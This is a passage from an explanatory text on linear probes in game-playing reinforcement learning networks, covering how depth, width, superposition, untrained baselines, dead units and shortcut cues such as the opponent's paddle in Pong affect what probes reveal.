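Suppose a Pong network has to determine whether the ball is heading for the paddle. The ball is in row b and was in row b′ one frame earlier. It will reach the paddle's side of the screen in three more frames, and the paddle is in row p. If the ball keeps its direction, it will miss the paddle's row by

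d = b + 3(b − b′) − p

| Frame | b′ | b | p | d | max(0, d) | max(0, −d) | Hit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| B | 4 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 4 | 5 | 10 | −2 | 0 | 2 | No |

A linear classifier that receives the three positions cannot separate frame B from frames A and C. The positions in B are halfway between those in A and C, so any weighted sum for B is the average of the sums for A and C. If the sums for A and C are on the same side of a threshold, the sum for B is too.

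The two hidden units in the table solve this problem. Their activations add up to 0 for a hit and to at least 1 for a miss, as long as the rows are whole numbers, so a linear classifier on this layer is always right. A unit in the next layer can turn the result into a single activation:

hit = max(0, 1 − max(0, d) − max(0, −d))

The network needs its early layers to find the edges and shapes of the ball and paddle in the picture. Later layers can then combine their activations. A linear probe could therefore detect edges in the first layers and positions soon afterwards, but it could detect whether the ball is heading for the paddle only in later layers.

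### The first layer-by-layer probes

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the practice of fitting a separate linear probe to every layer. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, probe error was 99% on the pixels, 94% after the first of 16 blocks of layers and 31% after the last. The error fell at almost every step and rose only once, from 76% to 77%.

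No layer can add information about the photograph, so the later layers must have made the existing information more accessible. Training directly pushes only the last layer to make the categories linearly separable. Alain and Bengio regard the steady improvement in the earlier layers as a by-product.

Their probes predicted the same categories that the networks were trained to output. DQN is trained to output action values, so action values should likewise become easier to decode in later layers, but the cannon's coordinate might not.

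Layers of different sizes are also hard to compare. For ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio averaged each feature map to a single number, which in a game-playing network would remove most information about position. For Inception v3, another image classifier, they gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations, although some layers had over 400,000. They acknowledge that this favours small layers. In DQN, a random sample of 512 activations would include the whole dense layer but only 4% of the first convolutional layer. Using every activation avoids this but makes the probe more likely to overfit on the larger layer, so a researcher should choose the probe's penalty separately for each layer.

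Some layers may do nothing useful. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately oversized 128-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, with a connection that let the signal skip the first half. The network learned the task, but the probes found no useful information in the skipped half.

### What depth lets a network express

Theorists have studied which functions a network of a given size can compute at all. A function that folds a line in two shows how depth can help:

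fold(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the result rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which makes two straight pieces. Applying the function to its own output gives four pieces, and each further layer doubles the number. Ten layers of two units each produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces. A single hidden layer gains at most one piece per unit, so it would need at least 1,023 units instead of 20.

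Adding depth can save far more weights than adding width. *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that a deep, narrow network can approximate any wide one, with the number of weights increasing only by about a factor of the wide network's depth, ignoring logarithmic terms. Replacing depth with width can require a much larger increase. Earlier theorems describe functions that a small three-layer network can compute but that a two-layer network can approximate only if it is exponentially large.

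Two networks could play almost identically even if only one had linearly decodable variables. For example, the narrow network of Vardi and colleagues packs all of a layer's activations into the digits of one number. In decimal, activations of 12, 07 and 45 would become 0.120745. Later layers extract the digits they need, so the output is nearly the same as that of the wide network it imitates. But a linear probe on the packed number would mostly track the first activation and miss the other two.

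"Narrow" is also relative to the size of the input. The construction needs about five units per layer for every input number, so DQN's 28,224 inputs would require about 141,000 units per layer, far more than any of DQN's layers has.

Trained agents may not use the extra capacity that depth provides. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using agents that control simulated walking and swimming bodies. They used 18 network designs with one to four hidden layers and 32 to 192 units. They counted *linear regions*, sets of inputs that activate the same units. Within each region, the output is a fixed weighted sum of the input plus a constant. In the folding example, each straight piece is at least one region.

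Along the paths the agents took, the number of regions was roughly proportional to the number of units, and deeper networks had only moderately more regions per unit. Cohan and colleagues therefore found nothing like the exponential growth that depth allows in theory. But they chose network designs that could all learn the tasks, so their result is weak evidence about tasks that only deep networks can learn.

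### Does depth make a variable's direction more consistent?

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) connects depth to linear probes more directly. It studies *abstraction*, which measures whether a concept changes a layer's activations in the same direction in different contexts. The paper's two concepts are shape and colour. In Space Invaders, they could be enemy height (high or low) and cannon position (left or right).

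Take the average activations when the enemies are high and subtract the average when they are low. Let u_left be the result for frames with the cannon on the left, and u_right the result for frames with it on the right. Abstraction is the cosine of the angle between them:

α = (u_left · u_right) / (‖u_left‖ × ‖u_right‖)

The abstraction α is 1 if u_left and u_right point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For example, if u_left is (3, 1) and u_right is (3, −1), α is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A probe fitted only to frames with the cannon on the left tends to work better on frames with the cannon on the right when α is higher.

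For a network with L hidden layers, the abstraction of the last layer at the end of training follows from

arctanh α_last = (arctanh α_in + L × arctanh α_target) / (L + 1)

where α_in is the abstraction of the inputs and α_target that of the outputs the network trains to produce. The function arctanh stretches the scale near 1 and −1. The last layer is thus a compromise between inputs and targets, and each added layer gives the targets more weight:

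| Abstraction of inputs | Abstraction of targets | 1 hidden layer | 4 hidden layers | 9 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

Depth raises abstraction if the targets are more abstract than the inputs, and lowers it if they are less abstract. Training on reward does not guarantee abstract targets. Suppose that in Pong, staying still earns a point only if the ball and the paddle are both high or both low. Moving the ball from low to high then raises the value of staying still from 0 to 1 when the paddle is high, but lowers it from 1 to 0 when the paddle is low. For this output, the abstraction of the ball's height is −1. DQN also estimates the values of other actions, so its targets as a whole may be more abstract than this.

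The formula depends on strong assumptions. It assumes two yes-or-no concepts whose four combinations are equally common. The network must be linear, with no ReLU, and its output weights must always be the best ones for its current hidden layers. Swapping "high" and "low" must leave the pattern of similarities between examples unchanged, and all the layers must change in step during training.

Yang and colleagues also tested small image networks that break several of these assumptions. Deeper networks again had more abstract last layers, and in an eight-layer network, abstraction rose from early to late layers. Their theory of ReLU networks covers only those with one extremely wide hidden layer. In these networks, abstraction depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, and ReLU generally weakens it. The effect of depth on a network such as DQN therefore remains uncertain.

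A variable can also be decodable when its abstraction is low. If u_left is (1, 3) and u_right is (1, −3), α is −0.8, but the first activation rises by 1 in both contexts. A probe fitted to both contexts can use that activation, provided the cannon's side does not affect it. A probe fitted only to the left context would rely mainly on the second activation and fail in the right one.

### Why later layers may drop the score

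Consider two Space Invaders screens that are identical except that one shows a score of 120 and the other 480. Points already earned don't affect future rewards, so both screens call for the same move and every action has the same value on both. Suppose the best move is left, and the network estimates its value as 2h₁ + 0h₂ from the two activations in its last hidden layer. The layer could treat the score in two ways:

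| Last hidden layer | Activations at 120 | Activations at 480 | Value of "left" on both screens | Can a probe decode the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the score | (3, 1.2) | (3, 4.8) | 6 | Yes |
| Drops the score | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 6 | No |

Both versions play identically, so the reward does not favour either one, and the score may or may not survive to the last layer. Once a layer gives the two screens identical activations, no later layer can tell them apart. In a simple chain of layers like DQN's, each added layer is therefore another place where the network can permanently lose the score.

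The score matters more in Pong, where a match ends when one side reaches 21 points. At 20 points, winning the next rally ends the match, so there are no further rewards. The best move may be the same as at 5 points, but its value is different. Retaining the score therefore helps a network estimate values, a benefit that doesn't apply to a network trained only to choose moves.

Cross and colleagues' comparison of DQN's layers with the pixels suggests that the later layers discard visual detail. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) reports a similar pattern in another DQN, which has six layers including the output. It compares the layers using CKA, a similarity measure that is 1 when two layers arrange the inputs in the same way. The first three layers scored close to 1 with one another, while the last two scored close to 0 with the earlier layers. The last two layers represent the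 inputs very differently from the earlier ones, but the scores don't show which variables those two layers have lost.

*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) describes a more direct test. The researchers trained recurrent networks to estimate action values in simple navigation tasks, then added randomly changing variables that had no bearing on the best action. The hidden states lost information about these variables during training. With four irrelevant variables, however, they still contained more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was more to know about variables that kept changing at random. The test tracked changes during training, not from one layer to the next.

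### Flat and peaked profiles in world models

Zhang fitted probes throughout the world models IRIS and DIAMOND. The table shows the R² of linear probes for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout at selected layers.

| World model | Layer | R² |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Frame encoder, before the transformer | 0.83 |
| IRIS | First transformer layer | 0.84 |
| IRIS | Sixth transformer layer | 0.85 |
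| DIAMOND | Lowest score in the early stages | −1.45 |
| DIAMOND | Last stage before the bottleneck | 0.78 |
| DIAMOND | Bottleneck | 0.81 |
| DIAMOND | One of the later stages | −0.27 |

Depth does not affect how well positions can be decoded from IRIS. Across all ten transformer layers, R² varies by only 0.01, about as much as it varies between test sets. For the paddle, R² is above 0.99 in every layer.

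The structure of a transformer makes a flat profile possible. Each block adds its result to a copy of its input:

h_next = h + F(h)

A residual block adds F(h) to its input h, so a probe with weights w gives a score of w · h + w · F(h) after the block. If the block adds nothing in the probe's direction, w · F(h) is zero and the same probe still works. DQN has no residual connections, so each layer must recompute the position to pass it on. Zhang suggests that the transformer in IRIS mainly handles changes over time, which a probe for positions in single frames would miss.

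DIAMOND shrinks the picture in stages to a small bottleneck, then enlarges it again. Other connections bypass the bottleneck, carrying details directly from the shrinking stages to the enlarging ones. Zhang proposes that, as a result, only the bottleneck needs to represent the state of the game abstractly.

The shape of this profile also depends on the type of probe. The stages at either end of DIAMOND are closest to pictures, and a linear probe on the raw pixels scored −1.31. At the later stage where the linear probe scored −0.27, a nonlinear probe scored 0.91, so the position was present. The nonlinear probe scored lower at the bottleneck, about 0.85, even though the linear probe scored higher there than at the later stage. The linear probe's dip at the later stage also depends on the game, since the probe scored 0.95 there in Pong.

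Neither profile shows what the last layers of an agent, which does not have to draw the ball, would keep.

### Plans in larger and smaller Sokoban agents

Besides their recurrent agent, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a feedforward ResNet agent with nine blocks to play Sokoban, and probed its layers for the direction in which each box would move. The probe's F1 rose over the first four layers to 0.639. A single probe given the activations of all the layers together reached an F1 of 0.845. The researchers suggest that different layers compute different parts of the plan. The combined probe also had far more activations to use, 1,024 per square, which may explain some of the gain. Either way, reporting only the best layer would understate how much of the plan the network represents.

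Bush and colleagues also found that probes for plans were more accurate in the later layers of a ResNet agent, but they could change the agent's plan by altering the first layer. They suggest that the agent forms an initial plan there and refines it in later layers. A plan may therefore start to influence the agent in an earlier layer than the one where it is easiest to decode.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the effect of size by comparing their main recurrent agent, which runs three layers three times per move, with one that runs a single layer once. Probes for box directions had an F1 of 0.84 on the larger agent and 0.60 on the smaller one. The paper also gives 0.723 for the smaller agent, so the gap may be only half as large. The smaller agent's probe predicted the next few box movements well but was worse at predicting those further ahead.

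This comparison favours the bet but does not isolate the effect of depth. The larger agent has three times as many layers, but it also performs nine layer computations per move instead of one, has 1.29 million weights instead of 0.99 million, and had probes that combined three layers. Comparing three layers run once with one layer run three times would help separate depth from computing time.

Waiting at the start of a level gave the smaller agent more computing time, and its decoded plans became longer and more accurate without additional layers. Waiting helped the larger agent solve levels with longer solutions, but it did not help the smaller agent do so.

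A plan can be decodable without being good, because the labels record what the agent goes on to do, and a probe scores equally well for predicting a mistake. The ResNet's F1 of 0.845 was close to the larger recurrent agent's, but the ResNet solved only 59% of medium-difficulty levels, while the recurrent agent solved 77%.

### Agents with up to 1,024 layers

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals, using networks with 4 to 1,024 layers. Deeper networks performed 2 to 5 times better than four-layer networks in tasks with a robot arm, more than 20 times better in some long mazes and more than 50 times better in tasks with a humanoid body.

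Much of the improvement was abrupt. With four layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, while with 16 it walked upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall in a maze. Wang and colleagues compared depth with width in three tasks. In all three, doubling the depth from four layers to eight helped more than widening a four-layer network to as many as 2,048 units per layer.

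These results measure how many of 1,000 time steps the robot spent near the goal, not whether variables can be decoded from the layers. The networks also received the robot's state as a list of numbers (17 to 268 in those three tasks), so they did not have to find positions in a picture. A sudden improvement could mean that a deeper network had begun to represent a new variable, or that it made better use of variables that shallower networks also represented. Probing networks with depths below and above the jump could help distinguish these explanations.

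To test directly whether depth helps mainly by combining earlier features, researchers could train Space Invaders agents with the same width but different numbers of layers, then probe every layer for the cannon's coordinate, the enemies' height and the miss distance. None of these studies did this. If the hypothesis is right, depth should improve the decoding of the miss distance much more than that of the cannon's coordinate, which a linear probe may be able to read from the pixels.

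## What width adds, and why wide networks are easy to decode

The bet also required the network to be wide enough, because a linear probe cannot decode every game variable at once from a layer with very few units, whatever the network has learned. In a very wide layer, however, a linear probe can often decode a variable even if the network is untrained, so a high score there is weaker evidence of learning than it seems.

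### The fewest units a linear probe needs

A layer must have at least k units for linear probes to decode k variables from it exactly, provided none of the variables is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant.

The proof uses the rank of a matrix, which is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. Write the k probes together as ẑ = Wh + b, where W has k rows and d columns. Its rank cannot exceed d. If d is smaller than k, there are numbers c₁ to c_k, not all zero, for which the weighted rows cancel:

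c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c_k w_k = 0

The same combination of the predictions, c₁ẑ₁ + … + c_kẑ_k, is then constant across frames. If every prediction were exact, this combination of the true variables would also be constant, so one of them would be a weighted sum of the others plus a constant, which contradicts the assumption.

Suppose a layer has two units, where h₁ equals the ball's column and h₂ equals its row. Any linear probe for the paddle's row has the form uh₁ + vh₂ + b, so its output depends only on where the ball is. It cannot track a paddle that moves independently of the ball.

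If the k variables are uncorrelated, the R² values of the best linear probes on a layer of d units add up to at most d, so their average is at most d/k. Each R² is the share of one variable's variance that lies in the space the activations span. That space has at most d dimensions, and uncorrelated variables are perpendicular directions, so their shares can total at most d. With three units and five uncorrelated variables, the average R² cannot exceed 0.6. Correlations between the variables loosen this limit, because a probe can then predict one variable partly from another.

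DQN's dense layer has 512 units, so the bound allows far more variables than the six labels in Pong or the seven in Space Invaders. The bound applies only to linear probes, because a nonlinear decoder could extract several variables from the digits of a single activation, as in the construction by Vardi and colleagues.

### More features than units

A layer can represent more quantities than it has units if only a few of the quantities are active at once. Elhage and colleagues (2022) called this *superposition*. Each quantity, or *feature*, has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap.

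Take three rare events in a game, A, B and C, and a layer of two units whose activations may be negative. The directions for the events are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When several events happen together, their directions add up. A simple linear probe for an event multiplies the activations by that event's direction:

| Events happening | Activations | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
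|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.25 detects every event correctly when at most two happen together. The scores are poor measurements, though, because the score for A drops from 1 to 0.5 when B also happens. When all three events happen, the activations are the same as when none do.

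*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) describes how interference can produce a false reading for an inactive feature or distort the reading for an active one. Larger activations do not help, because they magnify the interference as much as the signal.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) found in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that, with a nonlinear decoder, the number of units a layer needs grows roughly in proportion to k, the number of features active at once. With a linear decoder, it grows almost with the square of k, according to the summary in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Doubling the number of active features therefore requires about four times as many units with a linear decoder, instead of about twice as many.

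A rough calculation shows where the square comes from. Two random directions in a layer of d units overlap by about 1/√d. If k features are active and all the overlaps shift a score in the same direction, the error is about k/√d, so keeping it constant means increasing d in proportion to k². This is the worst case, and the average error can be smaller because overlaps often cancel. For a fixed k, the total number of features a linear probe can read grows exponentially with width.

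Superposition works best for features that are usually inactive. It therefore helps little when a layer represents a coordinate as the strength of an activation, because the player and the ball have a position on every frame. It helps more with a place code, since the player occupies only one of many columns at a time. In either case, interference from other features can lower a linear probe's score even when the layer represents the feature as a direction.

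### Why untrained units can be enough

Adding units also makes variables easier to decode when the units are random. Take the signed gap g between two objects. A linear probe cannot compute the unsigned distance from g. Now pass g through an untrained layer in which each unit has a random weight w and no constant, so that its activation is max(0, wg). Units with positive weights output a multiple of max(0, g), and units with negative weights output a multiple of max(0, −g). A linear probe can compute the distance exactly if the layer has at least one unit of each kind. If both signs are equally likely, the chance of this with n units is

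1 − 2 × (½)ⁿ

which is 50% for two units and 99.8% for ten. The step that removes the sign takes place in the network, as it should if the probe's success is to count as evidence about the network, but nobody has trained the network to take it.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state the general result that a linear probe can decode almost any variable that changes smoothly with the input, given enough random units. The worry is that a wide network makes a variable easy to decode, even for a simple probe, without having learned anything. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address a different worry, that a powerful probe could learn to compute the variable itself.

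In symbols, let ψ_ω(x) be the output of a random unit with weights ω for the input x. The result covers variables that are a weighted average over all the random units that could exist:

z(x) = E[β(ω) × ψ_ω(x)]

where β(ω) is the weight of each possible unit. A layer of d random units is a sample from this population, and the probe can use the sample average:

ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σ β(ω_i) × ψ_ωi(x)

This works like an opinion poll, in which a large enough random sample gives nearly the same average as the whole population. If no unit's output exceeds K in size and the average of β² is at most B², the expected squared error is at most K²B²/d for each variable. For k variables, a total error of at most ε is therefore possible with probability at least 1 − δ once

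d ≥ kK²B² / (εδ)

For two variables with K = 1, B = 3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 3,600 units. This number is always enough, but far fewer may be enough too. A variable that changes abruptly with the input has a large B and needs more units, and the result may not cover one that jumps. The result also guarantees only that good weights exist, so a researcher still has to find them from a limited number of labelled frames.

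### Predicting the activations from the variables

Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two variables, each between −1 and 1. Fixed random waves turned the two variables into 256 numbers, which served as the picture. A network with a ReLU layer then turned the picture into a representation of 4 to 1,024 activations. For the untrained network, the R² of a linear probe rose smoothly with width and was close to 1 by about 100 units.

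The two variables are easier to decode from an untrained network in this simulation than they would be if the input were a game screen. The 256 waves are already random smooth functions of the two variables, so a linear probe could probably decode both directly from the waves, without the network.

Since the probe's score could not separate trained from untrained networks, Kutluozen and colleagues proposed three more tests. The most informative is *reverse prediction*, which uses the variables to predict the activations:

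reverse R² = 1 − Σ ‖h − Vz − c‖² / Σ ‖h − h̄‖²

Here V and c are the best-fitting weights and constants, and h̄ is the average of the activations. Suppose a layer has ten uncorrelated units with equal variance, where two hold the two variables and the other eight respond to other things. A linear probe on the layer has an R² of 1, but the variables explain only two tenths of the variation in the activations, so the reverse R² is 0.2.

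The second test takes the directions in which the activations vary most, as many as there are variables, and measures how well the variables predict them. The third fits a probe under one set of conditions and tests it under another. In the simulation, this meant fitting it to points near the centre of the range and testing it on points further out. With 1,024 units, the results were:

| Network | Linear probe | Reverse prediction | Main directions | Outside the fitted range |
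|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | Close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | About 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

*Weight decay* shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step. Kutluozen and colleagues, who trained these networks to output the two variables, suggest that it discourages weak representations. If a variable accounts for little of the variation in the activations, the output layer needs large weights to amplify it. Penalising those weights pushes the network to represent the variable more strongly.

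A layer can encode a variable and still have a low reverse R² for it, because a game-playing network has to respond to many things and a single coordinate normally explains only a small part of its activations. For one variable, the reverse R² cannot exceed the share of the layer's variation that lies along its main direction. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report each score as a fraction of the highest value possible for that layer and number of variables.

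### A trained image network and its untrained twin

To test real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 underwater scenes and 10,000 Western scenes. Every scene contained four people and two animals, and the probes predicted the two coordinates of each. The main network was DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. The researchers compared it with copies with random weights, and chose the ridge penalty separately for each probe. The table gives R² averaged over the 12 coordinates and both styles.

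| DINOv3 version | Activations | Linear probe, trained | Linear probe, untrained | Reverse, trained | Reverse, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 384 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Base | 768 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Large | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

As width increased, the untrained networks' scores rose and the advantage of training fell from 0.41 to 0.17. These versions differ in more than width, but the pattern matches what the random-features result predicts. Even with 1,024 activations, the untrained network's R² was well below 1, so we can't use the simulation's 100 units to estimate how many a real picture requires.

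Reverse prediction and the change of style both separated the trained and untrained networks much more clearly. When the researchers fitted probes for the base version in one style and tested them in the other, the average correlation between the predictions and the true coordinates was 0.46 for the trained network and 0.10 for the untrained one.

A linear probe on the raw image, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, had an R² of 0.995, higher than for any of the networks. Each person and animal moved within its own lane, which probably made the coordinates easy to read from the picture. The trained networks therefore did better than the untrained ones because they kept positions accessible, not because they made them more accessible than they were in the input.

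ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so its design is closer to DQN's. It scored 0.95 untrained and 0.93 trained, and its reverse R² was 0.22 untrained and 0.33 trained. A researcher who probed only the trained version could easily have credited training for a score that the architecture produces by itself.

Reverse prediction can also mislead, because a network can score high without having learned anything. On dSprites, a set of pictures that each show one simple shape, the untrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the trained one had 0.09. The linear probe, however, did better on the trained network. The shape's position and size account for much of the variation in these pictures, so a network that changes its input very little can score well.

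### How the ridge penalty changes an untrained score

With a fixed ridge penalty of λ = 1, the untrained base version of DINOv3 had an R² of 0.33, half of what it reached when cross-validation chose the penalty. The trained version's R² barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.91. The total variance of the untrained networks' activations was 14 to 29 times smaller than that of the trained networks, so the same penalty lowered their probes' R² much more.

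The effect is easy to calculate for a layer with one activation that is exactly proportional to the variable. If S is the sum of the activation's squared deviations over the training frames, ridge regression shrinks the predictions towards the mean by a factor of S/(S + λ), and

R² = 1 − (λ / (S + λ))²

With λ = 1 and S = 1, R² is 0.75. If the activation has 1/25 of the variance, S falls to 0.04 and R² to 0.08, although the layer contains the same information.

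This helps compare the two Atari studies whose untrained baselines disagree. The untrained encoder of Anand and colleagues scored well above guessing, whereas Zhang's untrained model scored far below it on every Breakout variable. Overfitting is a likelier cause of Zhang's scores than too strong a penalty. Zhang fixed the penalty at 1, but too strong a penalty pulls predictions towards the mean and R² towards 0, so it cannot explain scores that far below guessing.

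The number of activations per frame may be the main difference. Anand and colleagues gave each probe 256 activations and 35,000 training frames, and ended training when validation error stopped falling. Zhang does not say how the untrained model was built, but IRIS represents a frame as 16 codes of 256 numbers each, or 4,096 numbers if the codes are concatenated. By the approximation used earlier for Zhang's raw-pixel probes, with 8,000 training frames, 4,096 irrelevant inputs would lower R² by about 1.05, and 256 would lower it by about 0.03.

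Widening an untrained baseline therefore makes good weights more likely to exist but harder to find from a given number of frames. A fair baseline needs the same width as the trained network, its own penalty and many more frames than activations. Otherwise, a weak baseline can make training look more important than it was.

### How many units Pong requires

Norton's agents with frozen random filters needed little width to play. In Pong, Norton reports as few as one to three active units in the agents' 64-unit first dense layer, compared with 58 to 64 in agents with trained filters. Norton counted a unit as active if its average activation was above 0.01.

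The agents with the lowest of these counts, one or two active units, played badly and lost by averages of between 0.9 and 11.5 points. But two agents with three active units played well. One won by 15.2 points on average, and still won by 14.8 when Norton silenced all the other units in the layer. When Norton silenced the three active units instead, it lost every match 21–0. This second test is less informative for agents with trained filters, because silencing all 64 of their units leaves later layers with no information about the screen.

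Norton also varied the width of the layer:

| Width of the layer | Active units in each agent | Best average winning margin of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 19.1 |
| 64 | 3, 6, 8 | 19.2, 19.8, 20.7 |
| 128 | 5, 14 | 20.7, 19.2 |

The number of active units did not increase in proportion to the width. Six agents are too few to rule out a smaller increase, since the counts for the two agents with 128 units differed almost as much as those for the whole group.

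Norton estimates that Pong has five variables. By the rank bound, linear probes on three active units cannot decode all five exactly, and their average R² is at most 0.6 if the variables are uncorrelated. The average could be higher in skilled play, because the paddle tends to follow the ball and so their positions are correlated. These agents still clearly show that a network can play well without having a layer from which linear probes could recover the whole state.

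The bound applies to each layer separately. In the agent that won by 15.2 points, 46 units were active after the second dense layer. A linear probe there would have more activations to use, but all of them depend on the three active units before them. The second layer could make nonlinear combinations of those three numbers easier to decode, but it could not recover information missing from them.

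Norton examined the other three-unit agent more closely. The activity of two units varied mainly with the action the agent chose. The third was almost useless for telling actions apart but was correlated with the agent's estimate of future reward, and silencing it cut the average winning margin from 19.4 to 7.4. A nonlinear model predicted this estimate from the three units with an R² of 0.993. A close fit is expected, because the part of the network that makes the estimate receives almost no other input. The differences between the units still suggest that they carry information about what to do and how well the game is going, which need not include separate coordinates for the ball and paddles.

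### What the number of active units measures

Norton first interpreted the number of active units as a sign of a game's complexity. Agents with frozen filters had 19 to 26 active units in Breakout and 42 in Space Invaders, which matched the order of Norton's rough estimates of 20 and more than 40 variables.

As partial support, Norton reported that the Atari benchmark has 6 labels for Pong, 10 for Breakout and 14 for Space Invaders. The benchmark's own table lists 6, 35 and 7. By those counts, Breakout has by far the most labels and Space Invaders has only one more than Pong, so ranking the games by labels no longer gives the same order as ranking them by active units.

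Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, withdrew the interpretation after testing another explanation. A ReLU unit is *dead* if it outputs zero for every screen. It then receives no training signal and normally stays dead. Norton found that more units die when the inputs to a layer lie far from zero compared with how much they vary, a ratio called the *offset*:

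offset = ‖average input‖ / √(total variance of the inputs)

Suppose a unit has a single input that is 9 on half the screens and 11 on the other half. The average is 10 and the variance is 1, so the offset is 10. With a weight of −0.5 and no constant, the unit's sum is −4.5 or −5.5, so it is dead. Subtracting 10 from the input changes its values to −1 and 1, so the same unit outputs 0.5 on half the screens and can learn.

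Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, and random filters roughly preserve the offset of the input image. The median offset after the random filters was 27.5 in Pong, 2.9 in Breakout and 1.3 in Space Invaders. Pong, which had the largest offset, also had the fewest live units.

To test whether the offset was the cause, Norton subtracted the average screen from every Pong screen, keeping the game and the random filters the same. The number of live units, now defined as those that switch on for at least 1% of screens, rose from 3–6 to 59–63. Norton also tried shifting the filters' output without changing the screens. Lowering the offset this way left 56 to 63 units alive, and raising it left 2 or 3. Norton concludes that the count alone cannot show how complex a game is.

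The count also seems to depend on how far one training step can move a unit's sum, though the evidence for this is weaker. With the optimiser Norton used, that distance is roughly the learning rate times the number of inputs, which is 0.00025 × 3,136 = 0.78 for a unit in the first dense layer and 0.00025 × 64 = 0.016 for one in the second. In Breakout, the first layer lost about 75% of its units and the second about 27%.

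More live units did not always mean better play. Subtracting the average screen from the input helped in Pong, where every agent trained this way reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none trained on the original screens did so in 50 million. In Breakout, the subtraction kept more units alive but did not clearly improve the average score. Dividing the first dense layer's learning rate by 49 also kept more units alive in Breakout, but those agents scored lower, perhaps because they learned more slowly.

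The Pong comparison used six sets of random filters, with one run per setting. Lowering the offset also made the layer's inputs smaller overall, so Norton could not separate the effects of the two changes. Norton also did not check whether silencing the live units in these agents would ruin their play.

The rank bound applies regardless of why the other units are dead. Linear probes can't recover five independent variables exactly from an agent with three live units, while an agent with 60 has more than enough. Norton's paired Pong agents share the same random filters, so they would be a good test of whether the extra live units make positions easier to decode or mostly repeat the same information.

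## Does the network use what can be decoded?

A network may retain the ball's height in Pong without using it, just as it may retain the score in Space Invaders. A probe for the ball's height may also respond to something else that moves with the ball, such as the opponent's paddle, which the game moves toward the ball's height.

### The opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, recorded every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames. If a network represented only the opponent's paddle, a linear probe could therefore still predict the ball's height with an R² of 0.996², or about 0.99.

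Reward can hardly distinguish the two either. Suppose an agent moves its own paddle towards the height

target = w × ball + (1 − w) × opponent

where w is the weight it gives to the ball. If the ball and the opponent's paddle are both at height 100, the target is 100 for every value of w, so an agent that watches only the opponent (w = 0) plays as well as one that watches only the ball (w = 1). If the opponent's paddle is stuck at 40 instead, the target is 40 for the first agent and still 100 for the second. An agent that weights them equally aims for 70 and also misses.

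Delfosse and colleagues came across this problem through agents whose decisions a person can follow, because they receive a list of objects, calculate relations such as distance and speed, and choose an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible, though it kept playing, and tested agents trained on the normal game. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

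| Agent | Normal Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained with PPO | 16.4 | About the level of random play (−20.7) |
| Object-based agent | 17.2 | About the level of random play |
| Object-based agent trained without the opponent's position | 17.5 | Still able to play |

DQN agents also collapsed. The last row shows that the ball alone is enough to play well, so the other agents did not need to rely on the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle is a more reliable signal because the ball flickers. This explanation is less convincing for networks that combine successive frames to remove flicker, as the original DQN does.

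Maps of the pixels that most influenced the network had not revealed the problem. They highlighted both paddles and the ball, which suggested that the agents were following the game sensibly. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) caution that such maps alone cannot establish that a policy uses a feature, and combine them with tests of behaviour. They cite an earlier finding that researchers had experimentally verified only 7% of their interpretations of such maps.

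### Changing the game instead of the network

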